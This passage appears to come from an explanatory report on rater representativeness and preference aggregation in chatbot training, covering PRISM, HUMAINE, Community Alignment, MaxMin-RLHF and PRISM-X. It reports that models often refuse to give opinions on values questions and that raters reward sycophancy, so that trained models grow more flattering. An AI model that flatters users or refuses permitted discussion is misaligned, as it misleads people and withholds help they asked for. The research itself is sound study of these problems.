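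Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and some open models, including Zephyr, ranked significantly higher. Chatbot Arena's volunteers asked more about coding and practical tasks, while PRISM's participants were instructed to discuss values and controversies, where models often refuse to give an opinion. Refusals lowered a model's score, although refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Because the conversations differed, the rankings do not show that a broader public dislikes GPT models. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to show both groups the same prompts and answers.

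The survey suggests that the choice of raters matters most on questions of values. Participants rated how important various qualities were to them from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A narrow group of raters might therefore represent the public fairly well on the importance of factual accuracy, but poorly on how an assistant should discuss religion.

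### When a small group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to simulate how well a small group's choice of model would serve a larger population. They drew groups from the census-matched American sample, found the model that each group rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked that model. They used representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and groups of 100 with only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. They repeated the experiment with the British sample.

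Larger representative groups were more likely to choose a model that served the population well. This is the usual benefit of a larger random sample, since a group of ten can easily include several people with unusual tastes. Groups that excluded some people usually chose models that served those people worse. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that served the whole sample worse than those chosen by groups of 100 representative people.

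In an exception to this pattern, groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that the whole American sample liked better, on average, than those chosen by 100 representative Americans. Non-white participants, however, were worse off with the white groups' choices.

For example, suppose 70% of a population is white. White people rate model A 10 points higher than model B on average, and non-white people rate B 5 points higher than A. Across the population, A leads by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 40 points within each group, a representative sample of 100 people will wrongly put B ahead about 9% of the time. A sample of 100 white people will do so less than 1% of the time, because A's lead among them is larger and chance is less likely to reverse it. The white sample is therefore better at finding the model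 with the higher overall average, but it also picks B, the model non-white people prefer, less often.

A representative sample of 10,000 people would also choose A practically every time. In this example, non-white people are at a disadvantage because the developer chooses one model for everyone by its average rating, and a larger representative pool would not change that. The developer would have to change the aggregation rule, for example by offering both models.

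No model was the favourite of a majority in PRISM. In the American sample, the most frequently chosen model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer. Random choice would give 25%, so participants agreed to some extent. If they had compared all 21 models, the share choosing that model would have been the same or lower.

These simulations chose among finished models and did not train new ones. The ratings may also reflect the study's setting, since Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some people scored an offensive model highly because they thought it would be more entertaining for the next few turns.

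### A survey of values in five countries

The participants in PRISM rated whatever the models happened to write. Zhang and colleagues instead gave people a deliberate range of answers. Their survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India used everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. About 70% of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs:

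- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority, while secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise personal autonomy, diversity and participation in decisions.

For each of these prompts, participants chose among four answers. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta. To place a person on the traditional to secular-rational dimension, Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 for traditional, 0.5 for balanced or 1 for secular-rational, and averaged the scores. They scored the other dimension the same way.

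People in every country varied widely, and substantial numbers fell into each combination of values, but the five countries looked much alike. For these everyday prompts, a developer would therefore have learned more about the range of values by recruiting varied people within one country than by recruiting similar people from several.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where their answers fell. In English, almost all the answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, whichever company had made the model. Only 41% of the human participants scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. This is a generous test, because a participant who is far more secular than the least secular model can still count as matching the models.

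The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. This suggests that the models can write answers that reflect these values but rarely do so by default in English.

### How much the 41% figure shows

The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice among the four options would give 25%. Many people, especially in the United States, were therefore content with an ordinary answer when they could have chosen one that emphasised particular values.

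Zhang and colleagues omitted the default answer because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it often gave people two options at the same end of the scale. When they restored these choices, participants' scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant number of people in every country still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

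Leaving out so many choices also makes each person's score less precise. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and about 14 of those 20 concerned the two dimensions. If these were evenly divided, each dimension had about seven prompts, and an average American's score on it rested on only about three choices. If people picked at random among the three remaining answers, their scores would still vary around the midpoint with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Some of the apparent variety in values is therefore probably due to chance.

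The 41% figure is best read as a comparison of how people and models lean. It does not mean that the other 59% of people disliked the models' answers. The survey included only a few prompts for each type of use, and participants judged replies to questions they had not asked. Someone who chose a religious reply for a bereaved stranger might want a different reply if they were bereaved themselves.

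### Preferences for answers that nobody offers

Recruiting representative raters cannot solve the problem caused by the models' similarity. Developers usually generate the candidate responses to a prompt independently. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses contained an answer with traditional values, and only 30% contained one with survival values. In the other sets, a rater who wanted such an answer could not choose one.

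If half of a perfectly representative pool would choose a traditional answer whenever one was available, but only 15% of comparisons included one, traditional answers would receive only 7.5% of all choices. A developer who only counted choices would conclude that hardly anyone wanted traditional answers.

A Bradley–Terry model avoids that mistake because it accounts for which answers each person could choose. It can learn that half the pool prefers the traditional answer in the sets that contain one. But only 15% of the data provide evidence about this preference, and the model has to extrapolate to prompts for which nobody saw a traditional answer. This is the kind of overlap failure that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe.

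Generating more answers in the usual way is inefficient. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage in sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% per answer, and a developer would have to show each rater about 23 answers to reach 60% coverage. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not reliably help either, because an answer can use unexpected words and still express the usual values.

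Using more models may not help much, since different models often write similar responses. Zhang and colleagues report this for 21 models. They also cite a study of 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users, in which different models often gave very similar responses even though the prompts had no single correct answer.

### Asking one model for different answers

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by having a single model write all four answers at once, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction did not mention religion, tradition or any other particular value, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

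The researchers then tested whether this variety helped models to learn. They built three training sets that paired the opening prompts from PRISM with different answers. One set had independent answers from Llama 3.3, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had Llama's deliberately varied answers. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and always chose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition.

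The researchers trained two sizes of Llama model on these choices and had the same GPT-4o judge compare each trained model with its original version. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for the larger model when trained with a method that uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

| Value the judge favoured | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
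|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The judge favoured the same value every time, so disagreement between raters could not have caused the poor results in the first two columns. The candidate answers differed too little for the judge's choices to teach the model much. Using answers from 21 models instead of one barely helped, but asking a single model for varied answers helped a great deal.

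The other two ways of retraining the models gave broadly similar results. With varied answers, most win rates for traditional, self-expression and survival values were between 70% and 90%. For secular-rational values they were only 55% to 70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way and had less room to change. Putting ten examples of preferred answers in a model's instructions, instead of retraining it, was less reliable. For survival values, the smaller model's win rate was 49% with examples from PRISM and 43% with examples from the varied set.

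No people rated the trained models. The judge agreed with hand-applied labels on 86% of test comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. The experiment used the same judge for training and testing, which is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn that judge's preferences but doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the result. It also trained each model towards one end of one dimension, while a developer usually has to serve people at both ends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they tested the training on only two dimensions of value.

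The remedy also depends on the model generating the right alternatives. Even among the varied sets, 40% had no traditional answer. On more specific subjects, such as the customs of a small religious community, the model may not generate the answers members would want. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues had about 200 people in each country write their own preferred replies to several prompts, which can reveal preferences that a model's answers would miss.

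### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 hired annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers in each turn of a conversation. All were deliberately varied except for one default answer in the first turn.

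The design also addresses the problem of people judging only their own prompts. Annotators began with prompts the researchers had prepared, then wrote some of their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, compared with one per prompt in PRISM, so a developer can compare different people's choices among the same answers. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, far more often than the clinicians on MedArena, for whom an explanation was optional.

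Recruiting the annotators was harder than varying the answers. The researchers asked a data-labelling company for annotators who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity, using national figures for ethnicity where they had none for AI users. The first round fell well short of that target, so they ran a second to recruit the missing groups.

In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 needed help by video call to use the annotation software, and many finished late or not at all. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, and in the United States only 8% of annotators had no education beyond secondary school. Annotators in every country also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked explanations written in English. Brazilians who spoke only Portuguese could not take part, even though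 the dataset contains Portuguese conversations.

Zhang and colleagues therefore identified a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches the target for each country on age, gender and ethnicity. They warn against treating it as fully representative because it does not match on education. The dataset's annotators are also different people from the 15,000 surveyed, so the survey's more careful sampling does not apply to the training data.

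### Rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

Even a well-balanced sample may include too few people from a small group to show what that group prefers. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) addressed this by recruiting similar numbers from each of 22 demographic groups in Britain and the United States, based on age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Their project, HUMAINE, had 23,404 participants and compared 28 models. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. For the overall ranking, they weighted the results to match census data.

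Participants chose their own subject and wrote at least three messages. Each message went to two unnamed models at once. Participants then said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, or declared a tie.

Age made the largest difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. A developer with mostly young raters could therefore overestimate how much older people would like a model.

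However, ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in votes could move one of them several places. The top rank depended less on who the raters were. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and also ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

Participants also found some qualities much harder to compare than others. They declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. Someone who asks two models for a soup recipe, for example, learns little about how either would treat a person in a crisis. If the second explanation is right, more varied raters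 would not help unless they also had more demanding conversations.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports later results, with data up to June 2026 from 23,707 people on 51 models. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged the models. Yet some models ranked three to four places higher in one country than in the other.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer model A to model B. If the two groups are the same size, age explains only 1% of the variation in individual votes, so knowing someone's age barely helps predict their choice. But the winner still depends on the age group, with A winning among younger people and B among older people. Demographic balance can therefore matter in a close vote even though people of the same age often disagree.

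The low figure also means that demographic quotas leave out most of what makes people judge differently. Prolific found that the same person often judged unrelated conversations similarly, for example by letting one quality decide the result. It plans to test whether psychological measures predict these habits better than demographics do. It has not yet had people repeat the same comparisons, so it can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from stable preferences and how much from inconsistency.

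### Flattery in a balanced pool

HUMAINE also provides some evidence that balanced recruitment does not remove the preference for flattery. Prolific used a language model to score how sycophantic each model had been in 49,383 conversations that produced a clear winner. The more sycophantic model won more often. After accounting for the overall strength of the two models, an advantage of one standard deviation in sycophancy raised the odds of winning by 12%. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

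Achieving the user's goal mattered more. A model that was one standard deviation better at this than its opponent had about a 56% chance of winning, up from 50% in an even contest. Longer answers had no advantage.

Without the adjustment for model strength, the apparent effect of sycophancy was much larger, equivalent to winning about 57% of the time. A developer who pooled all the votes could therefore reward flattery more than people's choices justify. The cause of the difference is unclear. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happened to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, which should have made the unadjusted effect smaller.

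These participants rated conversations they had chosen themselves, so their ratings are closer to normal use than those in many laboratory studies. But the conversations were not randomly assigned to be sycophantic or honest, and a language model did the scoring. The result suggests that a slight preference for flattery persists in a demographically balanced pool, but it cannot show how strong that preference is among people outside the panel.

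### How representative paid panels are

A panel that matches the census can still consist of unusual people. Prolific participants have chosen to join a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and then chosen which study to take. Kirk and colleagues point out that such participants are necessarily active internet users and tend to be younger and more educated than the public. In their study, 84% of participants had already used language models, directly or within another product, by the end of 2023. The accountant's mother, who does not use a chatbot, is unlikely to have joined a panel like this.

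The pool is also much larger in some countries than in others. When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM, Prolific had about 112,000 members fluent in English. Just over two-thirds lived in the United States or Britain, and only 196 lived in Asia outside Israel. Every eligible member in Africa lived in South Africa. PRISM's participants came from many countries but cannot represent the people of most of them. In addition, 99% of the text in the dataset is in English.

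Even the British and American samples were less representative than their name suggests. Prolific matched them to the census on age, gender and ethnicity separately, without checking the combinations. A sample can therefore have the right number of women, Asian people and people aged 45 to 54 but no Asian women of that age, as happened in PRISM. If Prolific could not fill a place quickly, such as one for someone over 65, it gave the place to someone from another group.

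Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this by selecting participants who together matched the census more closely, which left 243 people in Britain and 230 in the United States. Every group was then within about 7 percentage points of its target share, but the British sample still had too few people over 65 and the American one too many white people. The smaller samples also made the results less precise, since even a random sample of 230 has a margin of error of about 6.5 points in a close vote.

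HUMAINE's much larger sample reduces this random error. Like PRISM, it draws on Prolific's pool, so a result found in both could be caused by something their participants have in common. Petrova and colleagues did not set quotas for gender, education or income, and all three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in studies that use its participants. According to Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the project now also includes people from regions such as Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa.

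The vaccination surveys showed that a sample can closely match the census and still give inaccurate results. CVoter's sample in India did so, and its results were far off. The Axios–Ipsos poll, which recruited people through random home addresses, was much more accurate.

There is no official count of how many people prefer each chatbot answer, so researchers cannot check these panels in the same way. But they could recruit a few hundred people from randomly chosen addresses, lend a device to those without one, and ask them to judge the same prompts and answers as a paid panel. With 400 people, the random sample would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A much larger difference between the two groups would suggest that the paid panel was biased, if most of the people invited to the random sample took part.

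## Training experiments with feedback from different groups

Balanced recruitment determines whose choices enter the data, but the developer still has to combine those choices, usually into one reward model that trains one chatbot. A group can participate fully in the ratings and still have very little effect on the chatbot's answers.

### How little a 40% minority can change

Suppose 70% of a company's raters prefer answer A to answer B. The company then adds people it had left out. The wider pool matches the target population, and 60% of it prefers A. The preference bias is gone, and A's reward advantage has fallen from 0.85 to 0.41, as it did when silent users joined the vote.

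The company now trains its chatbot on these rewards. The standard objective, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence measures how far the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With two answers, the best possible result follows from the earlier formula for agreement with false beliefs, with 1/τ in place of β:

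odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^(reward gap / τ)

If τ is 0.1 and the original model gives A and B equally often, the chatbot gives B about 0.02% of the time after training on the first pool and about 1.7% of the time after training on the wider pool, although 40% of people prefer B.

| Share of the pool that prefers B | How often the chatbot gives B |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 1.7% |
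| 45% | 12% |
| 49% | 40% |
| 51% | 60% |

Adding B's supporters to the pool barely changes the chatbot's answers until the vote is close. Then a shift of a few points in the pool changes a large share of them. A stronger penalty would make this change more gradual. At τ = 1, the chatbot would give B exactly as often as people prefer it, but it would also give a plainly bad answer 10% of the time if 10% of raters chose it by mistake.

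### Pooling as a Borda count

With two answers, the pooled reward favours the one that most raters chose, but with three or more it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes that there is plenty of data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

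Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other two answers, but B has the highest count. A Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. If all three answers were equally likely at first and τ is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives B about 95% of the time.

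B may well be the better answer to give everyone, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But if raters with the same preferences had compared only A and B, A would have won. The choice of candidate responses can therefore decide the result even when the pool of raters is perfect.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would win.

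Pooling does less harm when people differ only by random variation that affects every answer alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted rewards then usually rank answers by their average benefit to users. This result does not cover groups with opposed tastes, because their differences are not random variation of this kind.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of group matters by training separate models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness. The researchers drew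 the answers at random from a shared set of 1,761, which avoids the confounding that arises when people write their own prompts.

For each comparison, they gave the two groups equal numbers of ratings and trained seven small language models on each group's share. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average score of the first group's models minus the average score of the second group's.

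| Groups | Participants | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 549 and 510 | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | 587 and 208 | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | 748 and 138 | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

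The experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, but it does not show that either group liked the resulting model, because no participants rated the trained models. GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may also be closer to one group's judgments than to another's. In the original ratings, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving an answer a higher score for emotional awareness, so the two groups might also have judged the trained models differently.

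How the researchers combined ratings made a larger difference than whether women or men supplied them. Each answer had about three raters, and the researchers compared five ways of handling their disagreements.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
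| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating provides about three times as much data as keeping one per answer, but that can't fully explain why it worked better than keeping only the most common rating. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. If three people rate an answer 5, 3 and 3 for toxicity, the most common rating is 3, which loses the objection of the person who chose 5. The average is 3.7, which rounds to 4 and preserves part of that objection. With so few raters and five possible scores, many answers probably had no single most common rating, and the researchers broke such ties at random.

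### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Choosing a single winner can also discard answers that most people would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a system that keeps only the more popular one will treat the other as a mistake.

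The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with no limit on how many they could accept. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

This figure is limited evidence of real differences in viewpoint, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended the losing answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

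Chua and colleagues did not train a model. A Bradley–Terry reward model would give every answer a reward, including the runner-up. The runner-up would be lost later, when training turns a small reward gap into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer. A developer who had asked which answers were acceptable could instead give both answers the same reward and let the chatbot use either.

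### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a different goal for training. Instead of maximising the average reward across everyone, they maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. The method has two stages:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. Refit each model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle. This does not require any demographic information.
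2. At each step of training the chatbot, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the chatbot to raise it.

The researchers first measured how badly a single pooled reward model serves a minority. They had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences and varied the relative sizes of the groups.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
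|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When the larger group outnumbered the smaller one 10:1, the pooled model predicted the smaller group's choices with 42% accuracy, worse than a coin toss. Enrolling enough of the smaller group to reach 1:1 raised that accuracy to 70%. But if the smaller group makes up one-eleventh of the target population, a perfectly representative pool would have a 10:1 mix and produce the same 42% accuracy.

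For three pairs of groups, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's, according to each group's preferences. Chatbots trained on the 10:1 pools won only 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences. The MaxMin chatbots won 56% to 60% of these comparisons and did no worse by the larger group's preferences.

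Each of these win rates comes from only 50 prompts and could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, although all three pairs showed the same pattern. The MaxMin reward models also appear to have learned from evenly mixed groups. Pooled training on an even mix won 52% to 54% by the same group's standards, so the method may have added only a few points. The chatbot experiment does not show whether the method can find a group that is a small share of the raters.

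Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also report that separate reward models were more accurate than a pooled one (68% against 47%). This is weak evidence because they simulated only 60 raters, and their pooled model did worse than guessing. They did not train a chatbot.

*MPO*, a paper on an alternative to MaxMin training that needs less computation, notes that competing goals can make MaxMin training unstable and that several reward models require more computing power (*MPO* (2025)).

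The principle is also disputable because it ignores the size of each group. Suppose 60% of people always want A, 40% always want B, and both groups care equally. MaxMin training would make the chatbot give each answer half the time, and would do the same if the split were 99 to 1. A small group that rewards harmful encouragement, like the 2% of simulated users in the therapy chatbot experiment, would therefore get as much weight as everyone else.

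It is also hard to tell which group is worst off. People's choices depend only on the gaps between rewards, so they cannot be used to determine the right baseline for each group. If one group's rewards all happened to be five points higher, that group would look better off and training would give it less weight. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that avoids comparing rewards across groups by judging each answer only against the rewards of its own preference group.

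### Personalised training with returning participants

Another option is to give different people different answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this on people whose ratings they already had. They brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants about two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which:

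- The original version had only Meta's own training.
- The pooled version had further training on all the PRISM ratings.
- The personalised version trained on the same ratings but also learned a short code for each participant, which it read before their prompt.
- The prompted version received a written description of the participant, based on their demographics or a summary of their past preferences. Some participants got a larger model for this version.

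Participants chose the best of four opening answers, continued all four conversations, and then rated each one from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The last two columns compare each version with the original.

| Version | First answer chosen | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
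| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled version achieved about three-quarters of the personalised version's gain in ratings. The 1.5-point gap between them was statistically significant, but participants did not clearly rank either version higher after full conversations.

Kirk and colleagues did not find that pooling feedback from people with contradictory preferences produced a model that suited nobody. In these conversations, people apparently had enough preferences in common for pooled training to help, unlike the supporters of A and B. The pooled version may still have served some group badly, since the result is an average. It may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, by learning what people who ask about a certain topic tend to like. The experiment had no version trained on a narrower pool of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the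 gain came from the variety of the raters.

The shared preferences included longer and more flattering answers. First answers from the pooled and personalised versions averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and each additional 100 characters raised the odds of a participant choosing an answer by 57%. The personalised version kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for length, while the pooled version's advantage shrank more. A language model also rated the answers for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the two versions trained on feedback from people born in 75 countries scored half a point higher than the others. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

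The personalised version took little computing power to run. Its code took up as much space as 10 tokens (words or parts of words), while the written descriptions took up 175 to 581. But the prompted versions used fairly small models and simple instructions, so the most advanced models might make better use of a description.

Personalised training also needs ratings from each person it serves. A user who has rated no answers gets a generic code learned from everyone else, so they would gain nothing from the personalisation until they started rating.

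### What representation is for

The weight a minority should get depends partly on why the developer is asking people for feedback. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

In the first role, annotators extend the designers' judgement. A company may have a policy on harassment but no time to apply it to a million answers, so it hires people to judge as it would, and it can overrule anyone who applies the policy wrongly. Recruiting a wider group of annotators helps here only if the new ones apply the policy more accurately, or can apply it in languages that the existing ones don't read.

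Annotators can also supply evidence. To find the correct dose of a medicine for a child, a developer needs annotators who know the answer. A broader public might make the data worse, as the adults in Bangalore who preferred unnecessary antibiotics suggest. But a representative sample is a direct way to find out whether most people would find a joke offensive. The developer should then keep the full split of opinion, because a majority vote would treat a joke that offends 45% of people the same as one that offends 5%.

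In the third role, annotators have authority: their decision gives the company a reason to act even if its designers disagree. A representative group might decide how far a chatbot should go in arguing for a political position. Coyne suggests that annotators could gain this authority if the company selected them at random or as a representative sample and agreed to be guided by their decisions. Leaving out a group would then be a fault even if its votes would not have changed the result. A million hearts from self-selected users would not have the same authority, even if they closely matched public opinion.

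Ali and colleagues argue for something close to this third role when they write that expert knowledge should serve democratic inclusion "rather than replace it". But part of their support is that keeping everyone's ratings made their models less toxic, which treats the ratings as evidence. Unlike an argument from authority, this one depends on the toxicity scores, and it would count against inclusion if keeping dissenting ratings had made the models more toxic.

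Authority alone does not determine how to combine the votes. Coyne describes majority rule as the usual starting point and notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose on one issue can win on another. The 40% who prefer B have less reason to accept the result if the same people lose on every prompt. A religious minority whose preferred answers always lose could fairly ask for its votes to count more, or for a version of the chatbot that suits it.

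Coyne recommends dividing the task and giving each part to the appropriate annotators. For an answer about a child's fever, doctors could check the dose, parents could judge whether the advice is clear, and a representative group could decide how readily the chatbot should give medical advice.

The annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Developers often judge annotators by how often they agree with each other or with the designers' answers. This is reasonable when annotators are applying a company policy or reporting facts. When the developer has recruited them to represent the public, removing those who disagree discards some of the opinions it set out to collect.

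## Tests of statistical correction

A developer could also keep a skewed pool of users and correct for the skew afterwards by counting some responses more than others. This is usually cheaper than recruiting new people, but how well it works depends on what the developer knows about the people who didn't give feedback.

### Weighting by the chance of a response

Inverse-probability weighting counts each response in inverse proportion to the chance of receiving it. If a user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of clicking a feedback button, their click stands for 1,000 users. Suppose there are N users. Let y be 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, R be 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, and p be that user's chance of clicking. The estimated share of satisfied users is

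(1/N) × sum of (R × y / p) over all users

On average R equals p, so the two cancel and leave (1/N) × the sum of y, which is the true share. The method works only if every user's p is above zero, because no weight can make up for people who never respond.

In region 1 of the earlier two-region example, 800 satisfied and 600 dissatisfied users clicked, so recorded satisfaction was 57%. Satisfied users had a 0.1% chance of clicking, so their clicks represent 800 / 0.001 = 800,000 people. Dissatisfied users had a 0.3% chance, so their clicks represent 600 / 0.003 = 200,000 people. Weighted satisfaction is therefore the true 80%, with a margin of error of about 2 points from 1,400 clicks.

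The catch is that the click rates depend on satisfaction, which the company doesn't know for the users who stayed silent. It knows three numbers: a million users, 800 positive clicks and 600 negative ones. If q is the share of satisfied users, a their click rate and b the click rate of the others, then

1,000,000 × q × a = 800 and 1,000,000 × (1 − q) × b = 600

These two equations have three unknowns, so any value of q between 0 and 1 fits if the click rates are chosen to match. The company's estimate of q therefore depends on what it assumes about the click rates.

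| Assumed click rates | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Satisfied users twice as likely to click | 40% |
| Both equally likely | 57% |
| Dissatisfied users twice as likely | 73% |
| Dissatisfied users three times as likely (true) | 80% |
| Dissatisfied users five times as likely | 87% |

A rough guess improves on the raw figure if it is in the right direction and makes it worse otherwise. Collecting ten times as many clicks would not change the five estimates.

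Hearts are even harder to correct because, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, they have no negative counterpart and some answers draw reactions more readily than others. If 0.1% of answers get a heart, users may have liked 1% of answers and given hearts to one in 10 of those, or liked half and given hearts to one in 500 of those.

### Weights in recommendation systems

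Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this kind of weighting to film, song and shopping recommendations. They first tested it on a public set of film ratings, filling in every missing rating with a model's estimate so that they could calculate the true errors. They then hid about 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The first set had the larger average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026. But the visible ratings contained few one-star films, so without weights the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, and the first set looked better. With weights, the estimates matched the true errors.

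In that test the researchers had set the chance of seeing each rating themselves. For real ratings they had to estimate it. On the Yahoo! radio data, they used the formula

chance of a rating, given r stars = (share of r-star ratings in the log × overall chance of a rating) / share of r-star ratings among all songs

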